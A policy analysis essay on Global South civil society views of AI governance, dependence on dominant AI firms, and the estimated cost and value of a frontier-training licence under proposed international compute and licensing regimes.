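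The Forum's leading principle, common but differentiated responsibilities, comes from climate law. Under that law, all states must act on climate change, but rich states owe more because they caused more of the damage and have more money. The coalitions argued that trade, tax and intellectual property rules move wealth from the South to the North, so rich countries should pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South run themselves. The principle is awkward to apply to China, because climate treaties class it as a developing country but the coalitions named Chinese companies alongside American ones as the firms that dominate AI. They didn't say whether China should pay or receive funding.

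The coalitions wanted communities to decide how others use and reuse their data, and wanted privacy protected for groups as well as individuals. After the Dialogue, they joined three other coalitions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which addresses people missing from the data. The 2.2 billion people who are offline are largely absent from AI training data, and the five coalitions doubted that internet access alone would fix this. They asked governments to treat collecting data about these people, with their consent, as urgent. Consent is the obvious way to distinguish between uses of data, since a community might reasonably want its language included in a translation model but not want its members' faces in a police database.

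They also wanted firmer funding commitments than the UN has offered. In its May submission, the Forum argued that private investors avoid projects with high risk and low returns, such as most basic AI infrastructure in poor countries, and asked for international public finance. The Alliance mentioned the Global Fund on AI by name, which the G77 had stopped doing by May, and wanted a way to track whether the money arrived. It also asked for funding for work that governments seldom mention, such as independent audits and testing AI systems in local languages before health or welfare ministries use them.

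### Where they part from the G77

| Subject | G77 statements, 2026 | The coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of AI governance | Closing development gaps | Protecting human rights, with development as one part |
| Limits on technology | Warned that restrictions on technology flows can widen the divide | Moratoria on surveillance, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons |
| Data | A strategic asset for development | Communities control its use; consent for new collection |
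| Money | Voluntary financing, concessional technology transfer | Public finance, with tracking |
| Companies | Stronger accountability | A binding UN treaty on transnational corporations |

These positions overlap on much, including the UN as a forum and the need to account for AI's environmental harm. They conflict most sharply over limits on technology. A moratorium on moving surveillance systems across borders would restrict technology flows, and the G77 said in May that governments must examine such restrictions carefully. The moratorium would also bind governments in the South, some of which buy these systems to watch their own citizens. The coalitions want international law to forbid such purchases, while policy space would leave governments free to make them.

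In July, the five coalitions asked governments to treat AI governance as a human rights matter "rather than solely a developmental one". They didn't reject national sovereignty, and the Forum even recommended the 2025 BRICS statement as a model, especially its attention to "development sovereignty". But the Forum wrote of the sovereignty "of all nations and peoples". The word "peoples" matters because it gives an Indigenous community a claim against its own government as well as against a foreign company.

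The Forum was also suspicious of the AI race that many governments want to join. It argued that powerful countries exploit poorer countries' fear of falling behind to push them into digital trade deals that don't suit their circumstances or their citizens. It preferred what it called frugal AI, meaning modest systems that communities help design and that use less energy and water.

The same division exists within Nepal. According to Sidgel, the government and businesses are pushing hard to take advantage of AI, while safety and human rights get much less attention. The state has recently adopted a national AI policy and directives on data centres. Sidgel wanted Nepal to stop treating AI as inevitable and to build up its own capabilities, data protection and cybersecurity first. The call for domestic capabilities could have come from a G77 statement, but the G77 doesn't talk about resisting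 "blind adoption".

The coalitions' priorities may differ from the public's. The coalitions represent at most 71 unelected organisations, which see the worst cases because they work on surveillance and digital rights. Survey responses are closer to the governments' position on optimism and trust in the state, but closer to the coalitions' on fear of losing control of AI and rules for foreign companies. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample in several developing countries to choose between chips, data rights, training and bans.

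### Whether wider access deepens dependence

Civil society's doubts extend beyond catching up. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the UN's plans to spread AI will strengthen the firms that already dominate it. He began with the UN Scientific Panel's finding that computing power, data and engineers are concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. The Panel also wants AI to spread quickly in health, education and farming. That requires private investment and technical help, much of which would have to come from the same companies. Each country that adopts AI would then become a customer of the firms whose power worries the Panel.

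Local ownership doesn't necessarily solve the problem. McNeil gives the example of a domestic company that builds a local data centre but fills it with Nvidia chips, depends on Microsoft and Amazon for cloud services, and runs OpenAI's models. This adds capacity but gives the state hardly any control. The proposed Global Fund could have the same effect if the big firms contribute computing time, models and training courses instead of money, because a ministry whose staff learned on one company's tools will tend to buy them. The Panel also warned that countries relying on foreign systems may "gain access to AI while losing practical control".

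The argument against refusing AI is that refusal leaves poor countries worse off. A clinic with no radiologist gains nothing by avoiding dependence on an AI system. Refusal also gives little protection, because scams, job losses and cyberattacks involving AI would reach the country anyway. A government with no experience of the technology would also be in a weaker position to buy it later. The South Centre acknowledged both sides of the dispute in Geneva, when it called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and warned in the same paragraph of growing dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on developing countries' own data.

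This reply only partly answers McNeil, who didn't advise anyone to refuse AI. He wanted the UN to admit that spreading AI and reducing the dominance of a few firms are separate goals, and to consider reforms that redistribute control. The Forum had a similar worry about "adverse incorporation", in which a country joins an unequal system on terms that keep it poor. McNeil's evidence is limited, though. He studied how the UN has written about AI since 2019, which can show what its officials assume but not whether access has made any country more dependent.

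In the Melbourne study, people in emerging economies reported more benefits from AI, including at work. ISCA, the Singaporean accountants' institute, cites a finding that more than 80% of respondents in India and Nigeria use AI to simplify tasks at work. Both findings rely on self-reports from people who are already online, so they are better evidence that access helps office workers in Lagos than that it helps the rural poor.

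The dominant firms gain as well. American models received about 93% of visits to the main language-model websites worldwide in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%, according to a RAND analysis cited in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). These figures leave out open-weight models that people run on their own machines, so the real American share is probably lower. Even so, ordinary access does not seem to have created much competition.

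India's public programme of shared chips fits McNeil's account, since private companies own the chips and collect the subsidised rent. Public open-weight projects such as SEA-LION and Latam-GPT fit it less well, because their makers can keep the models they have adapted whatever the original developers do next.

A proper test would track the spending of one access programme for several years, to see how much went to local firms and how much to the suppliers, and what users could still do when the subsidy ended. There seem to be no such evaluations.

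The terms of access to AI probably matter more than the amount. Writing from Asia, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argued in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that governments without their own experts can't negotiate confidently with the companies that supply frontier models, and may end up with laws written by foreign consultants. On that view, training a procurement officer does more to reduce dependence than a larger grant of computing time from the same supplier.

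### Frontier training and frontier restraint

Neither coalition asked for the right to train frontier models. Their closest request was for a "CERN for AI", named after the European laboratory where states share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The coalitions described a network of research centres with a central hub, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. A large enough facility could become a joint frontier project, but the Forum's preference for frugal AI suggests much smaller models.

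These groups did ask for restraint, mostly on how people use AI, but some of their wording goes further. The Forum wanted a precautionary approach to AI development as well as deployment, and binding standards to replace companies' voluntary safety promises. The five coalitions' July list of possible bans includes AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This item could cover a frontier model because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended. Such a ban would apply equally to laboratories in California and Bangalore.

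Civil society groups in the Global South disagree about how much attention such dangers deserve. The Alliance wanted the Dialogue to look beyond the "AI safety" of past summits to harms people already suffer, such as exploitation in data work, and objected to governance shaped mainly by "hypothetical future risks". Bąk and colleagues wanted the Dialogue to set up a standing group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. The group would help decide which capabilities call for collective restraint. They saw no reason to leave the subject to rich governments and frontier laboratories. Public First's respondents, who often brought up AI taking control, might well agree.

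Licensing the training of frontier models would do little about the coalitions' main complaints, facial recognition and social scoring, because both need far less computing power than a frontier model. The coalitions might also distrust a licensing scheme. In their joint statement they said the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy", and licensing a few American and Chinese companies would give that order a legal basis. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities offers one way to address this objection, since it would justify heavy duties on the licence holders and payments from them to everyone else.

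## What a training licence would be worth to a late-entrant state

Licence holders could pay other states to go without a licence, and a fair price would depend on what those states were giving up. No such licence exists yet, so there is no market price. Published proposals describe what a licence might allow, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what a state would have to spend to use one.

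### Who could train under the published proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government's rules for AI developers, including licensing and liability, meet an international minimum, and whether the government enforces them. The idea comes from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

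The pressure to qualify would come from trade restrictions. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggested that certified states ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified states, and perhaps also stop selling those states specialised chips. The scheme would not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

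A certified India could presumably license Indian developers itself, so this design doesn't reserve frontier AI development for a fixed list of states. It offers a country without developers, such as Kenya, continued access to trade and chips, which it mostly has already. In return, Kenya would have to write and enforce rules for an industry that barely exists there. The G77's objection to standards beyond many countries' capacity would probably apply. Trager and colleagues also thought that a few major players could found the organisation and agree the first standards, so most developing countries would join on terms that others had written.

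The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would give nobody a frontier licence. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to be catastrophic if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere, including the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable.

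The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join the Council later. Scher and colleagues propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and allowing economic sanctions against those that still refused to join. A late entrant would therefore have the same right to train as the two superpowers but much less say in how long the ban lasted.

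The offer to late entrants responds to a problem that Scher and colleagues think a ban would face, which is that developers outside it could catch up. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere. Other states' cooperation is therefore worth something, though Scher and colleagues also expect that Washington and Beijing together could bring nearly everyone in. They concede that neither government now has the political will. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains a similar plan for a global cap, which governments could enforce through the chip supply chain or the hardware itself, so that only authorised operators could run clusters above a set size.

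A single international laboratory could instead hold, in effect, the only licence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a version in which states that would otherwise have no part in the race gain some influence over it and a share of the benefits. The consortium would choose its researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with as much international representation as these criteria allow. Many members would never see the internal research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) outlines a "CERN for Frontier AI" whose members would use its models through an application programming interface (API), which gives access to a model while it stays on the developer's servers. Licensed organisations in each country could resell that access or adapt the models to particular uses.

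This is the closest any of the proposals comes to giving a late entrant a share in frontier development. But a member such as Senegal would have few engineers to send, so it would probably be more of a customer with a vote than a co-developer.

### What licence holders could offer instead

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most thorough treatment of the alternatives. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems and the money that AI earns. It also discusses a "Grand Bargain" in which states get these benefits if they join a safety agreement. The model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. If the promise is credible,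 a state may gain more by accepting the benefits and investing less in its own models than by entering a race to develop AI that it will probably lose.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treat access to technology as a reason for states to join. The details of each kind of benefit raise difficulties.

A country can use compute to train, adapt or run models, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a large amount of one resource is of little use without the others. Chips sit idle if nobody can program them, and engineers may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. If a training package did not lead to local jobs, part of the benefit would go to employers abroad.

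Access to finished systems is the easiest benefit to deliver, but it can be expensive relative to incomes. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Sending an advanced model a million tokens a month through its API and getting a million back cost about $18, or around 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token were falling quickly, so these percentages have probably shrunk. At the time, no leading developer varied its prices with local incomes.

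Cash would let a government buy whatever it needs most, including things unrelated to AI. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any profits above a very high threshold. But international promises about money have a poor record. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that when governments discussed new AI institutions at the UN in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

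American offers have been small as well. The US government pledged $100 million in 2024 for capacity-building and access to AI across the developing world. Its export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. An offer of $300 million to one country would therefore be very generous by past standards.

### What a frontier run costs

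As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single training run was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In training, an H100 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 145,000 chips, which would cost about $0.7 billion to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

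The rental price of $2 an hour is an assumption, but two checks support it. India's government says its subsidised rate of 65 rupees an hour is nearly a third of the world average, which would put that average a little above $2. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Over four years of constant use, that is roughly 90 cents an hour per chip, so $2 leaves room for electricity, buildings, staff, interest and some profit.

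A state that bought the chips would pay about $4.5 billion, although it would still have them when the run finished. It would also need around 200 megawatts of steady power, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling. In countries with daily power cuts, the power might be harder to obtain than the money.

Renting chips for the final run is only part of the cost. Developers run many experiments beforehand, and some large runs fail. If the experiments and failed runs use as much compute as the final run, they would add another $0.7 billion. Dennis and colleagues report that top researchers at leading companies can earn over $1 million a year. A team of 300 paid half that on average would cost $300 million over two years. Including the final run, the total would be about $1.7 billion, a third more than India promised its whole IndiaAI Mission over five years. Even if all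 45,000 of the Mission's shared chips matched the H100 and were used for nothing else, the final run would take more than ten months.

These numbers probably make training look easier for a newcomer than it would be. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ is more than a year old, and if the biggest runs have grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year, the final run would now cost about $2.3 billion at the same price per operation. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which would offset some of the increase. Renting enough chips would also be difficult. At the 2025 forum that Digital Watch summarised, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI said the problem was not only unequal access, because everyone needs more compute. A government that wanted 145,000 chips for a hundred days would have to outbid companies like OpenAI.

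At the same rates, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's ceiling, costs about $1.4 million, and one of 10²², the threshold for requiring approval, costs about $14,000. India's EKA-1 model may have slightly exceeded the ceiling, so a new run of its size could be illegal. MIRI's draft would therefore affect the modest national models that many developing countries can afford, as well as frontier models. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect governments to negotiate the figures.

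### Putting a value on the licence

A licence could be worth something to a state because the state may one day use it, and because holding it helps in negotiations in the meantime. Its value can be written as

p(O − F) + B

Here p is the chance that the state ever trains a frontier model under the licence. O is the value of having its own model, minus the cost of building and running it, and F is the value of relying on foreign models instead. B is the bargaining power.

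Suppose a middle-income state has an O of $20 billion, an F of $15 billion and a B of $50 million. These figures are invented. Licence holders offer the state $300 million in local compute and training if it gives up its claim to a licence. The licence is worth more than the package if p × $5 billion + $50 million exceeds $300 million, which happens when p is above 5%.

If there is also a 30% risk that the state loses access to foreign models altogether, the expected worth of relying on them falls to $10.5 billion, and the gain from having its own model rises to $9.5 billion. The licence is then worth more than the package at any p above about 2.6%. Other changes to the assumptions move this threshold just as much.

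| Change to the invented example | Chance of use above which the licence beats the package |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 30% risk of losing foreign access | 2.6% |
| Same risk, but an open-weight model worth $10 billion remains | 3.8% |
| Same risk, but losing access also means losing the chips to train with | 7.1% |
| Only an even chance that donors deliver the package | 2% |
| Own model comes ten years later, discounted at 8% a year | 10.8% |
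| Small economy, where an own model adds only $250 million | 100% |

Counting countries gives a crude estimate of p. Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as the main states at the frontier in January 2025, and said that companies in France, Canada and the UAE were also trying to get there. Those three countries make up under 2% of the 191 UN members other than the United States and China, and their companies may not succeed. More countries may try over several decades. Still, the count suggests that most late entrants would do better with the package, while a few, such as India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, have a p well above the average and might not.

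The size of the economy matters as much as p. A gain of $5 billion is around a tenth of a percent of India's annual output but about a third of Rwanda's, so the invented figures can't fit both countries. A small state's gain from having its own model could easily be less than $250 million, and then the licence would not be the better choice at any value of p.

The formula also treats the licence and the package as alternatives, although each makes the other more useful. Local chips and engineers would raise the chance that a state could train a frontier model later. If the package raised that chance, p, from 2% to 4% and the state kept a route to a licence, the increase would be worth another $100 million. A government would sensibly ask for both the package and a published way to qualify for a licence.

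The price also depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose a state has an 8% chance of ever using a licence, but only a 1% chance of using it in the next ten years. Leaving B aside, a permanent ban would cost it $400 million and a ten-year cap $50 million. The same $300 million package would exceed the cost of the cap but not of the ban.

B is the hardest term to estimate. A state might gain a seat in meetings, or better terms on an unrelated matter. It might also rent its licence out. Panama and Liberia earn fees by registering foreign ships, and a small state could similarly host a developer that had failed to get a licence at home, though the drafters of a scheme would have good reason to forbid this. If hosting were worth more than $300 million, the licence would be worth more than the package even to a state that would never train a model itself.

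### Whether a licence is empty without chips

Sceptics say that a state with no chips and no capital would get nothing from a licence. International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) support this view. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such data centre. A licence would change nothing for those countries this year or next.

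The best reply is that training costs fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability drops threefold each year. If that continued, matching the capability of 2025's $0.7 billion run would take about $3 million of compute in 2030, which dozens of developing countries could pay. Whether the treaty allowed such a run would depend on how it defined its threshold. The 2030 run would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A fixed limit near the 2025 frontier, such as 10²⁶ operations, would allow it, but MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would not. A limit on capability could also bar a country that had the money, chips and engineers.

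So the sceptics are right about today's frontier but could be wrong about a permanent threshold that is very low or that measures capability. However, foreign models of 2025 quality will also be very cheap by 2030, and open-weight ones may be free, which narrows the gap between O and F. A late entrant therefore has more reason to demand that the threshold rise as old capabilities become ordinary than to demand a licence now.

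States could also pool their money. Twenty governments that split a $1.7 billion project equally would pay $85 million each, which many middle-income countries could afford. They would need one licence between them. They would also have to agree on where to put the chips and who would run the company, which might be harder than raising the money.

### Equal status under the treaty

Some governments would object to a two-class system even if they had no plans to train models. India, which has claimed a right to develop its own models, would probably be one of them. These governments may fear that accepting a lower rank in one treaty would set a precedent for the next.

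The obvious comparison is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an equivalent for AI among four schemes that control of compute could help to enforce. Dennis and colleagues observe that non-nuclear states accepted the nuclear treaty's restrictions to improve global security, and that the resulting inequality has become more contentious over time. Yet nearly every state joined. Most accepted lower status in return for security and civilian technology, and the main states that refused, including India and Pakistan, had the ability and the motive to build a bomb.

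An AI treaty might divide countries in the same way. Malawi is unlikely to give up $300 million in computing and training for status alone, but India might, and no plausible package would change that.

The strongest answer to the demand for equal status is that governments can have it without holding licences. MIRI's draft bars everyone from training at the frontier, so no state is inferior in that respect, and certification applies the same test to every state. Inequality remains in the Executive Council under MIRI's draft and in states' ability to pass the test under certification. A state that cares about equality would therefore do better to bargain over Council votes and certification criteria than over a licence it would not use. This answer is weaker for a scheme that names its licence holders in the text, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in effect does by its definition of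 a nuclear-weapon state.

### Insurance against losing access

Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping has some basis, because companies already decide which countries to serve. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, according to Dennis and colleagues, and Anthropic also excluded Libya and Myanmar from access to Claude. Most of these countries face American sanctions, so the risk is much greater for a government that expects to quarrel with Washington.

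Dennis and colleagues warn that the danger could grow if a country built its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model under a generous agreement. The supplier's government could later threaten to withdraw the model unless the country changed some unrelated policy. Leading states could also create the shortage themselves by adding trade controls, then offer to relax them as a benefit.

A licence gives little protection against a cut-off. The United States controls the supply of advanced chips as well as many of the best models, and it could cut off both. In the invented example, this possibility raises the threshold from 2.6% to 7.1%, above the 5% that applied with no risk of cut-off. A state that began a frontier project on the day it lost access would also spend a year or more without a replacement, even if it could still get chips.

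A finished model on domestic servers protects a country against being cut off from foreign AI, but it need not be at the frontier or trained at home. Saved copies of open-weight models would keep most services running, and contracts with both American and Chinese suppliers would make a complete loss of access less likely. Negotiators could also ask for a clause that lets members keep using any model they already have, even if their standing under the treaty changes. Each of these measures costs far less than a training run. Fear of a cut-off is a good reason to pay for them, and for a rich state it may also be a good reason to train a model in advance, but it is a poor reason to hold an unused licence.

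### The effect on open-weight models

Late entrants have more to lose from what licensing might do to open-weight models, since several national and regional projects already build on them. Dennis and colleagues cite Meta's claim that people in over 150 countries have downloaded publicly available models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer's software may fetch the same files repeatedly. Interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggest some reasons people in developing countries value open systems, such as skipping stages of technological development and saving governments money.

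Licensing could reduce the supply of open-weight models. A regulator that wanted to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could not let its developer publish the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A scheme with few licences would also shut out challengers, who often publish their models to win users from the leaders. A shared laboratory that offered access only through an API would not publish its weights either.

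MIRI's draft would have the largest effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the proposed limit. They want people to keep using today's AI, so the ban would apply to new training. Countries could go on adapting the existing open models, but developers could not lawfully train successors of the same size, and limits on research would slow improvement in smaller models.

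Supporters of licensing reasonably reply that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous when anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards. Dennis and colleagues note that such harms would cross borders and could fall hardest on low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer resources to respond. Even without a treaty, continued access to open models is not guaranteed. As training costs rise, they say, the future of open models may depend on whether the market stays competitive, and companies that publish models today can stop at any time.

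Both sides could accept a scheme that kept the strongest models closed and protected open release of the rest. Licence holders might promise to publish models that pass safety tests, or to release older ones after a fixed period. A duty to publish would give late entrants a more reliable supply of models than they have now. The testing is the weak point, because developers that wanted to avoid competition from their own free models would have an incentive to declare them dangerous. Evaluators from unlicensed states would need enough access to check those claims.

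In the formula, F is the value the state gets from foreign models, including open-weight ones. For a state that never trains at the frontier, F is by far the largest amount that a treaty could reduce. With the invented figures, a scheme that made foreign models 2% less valuable to the state would cost it $300 million, as much as the whole package is worth. If losing open weights cut F by a fifth, the state would need $3 billion in compensation. A licence would add only $50 million, plus the value of the small chance that the state would use it.
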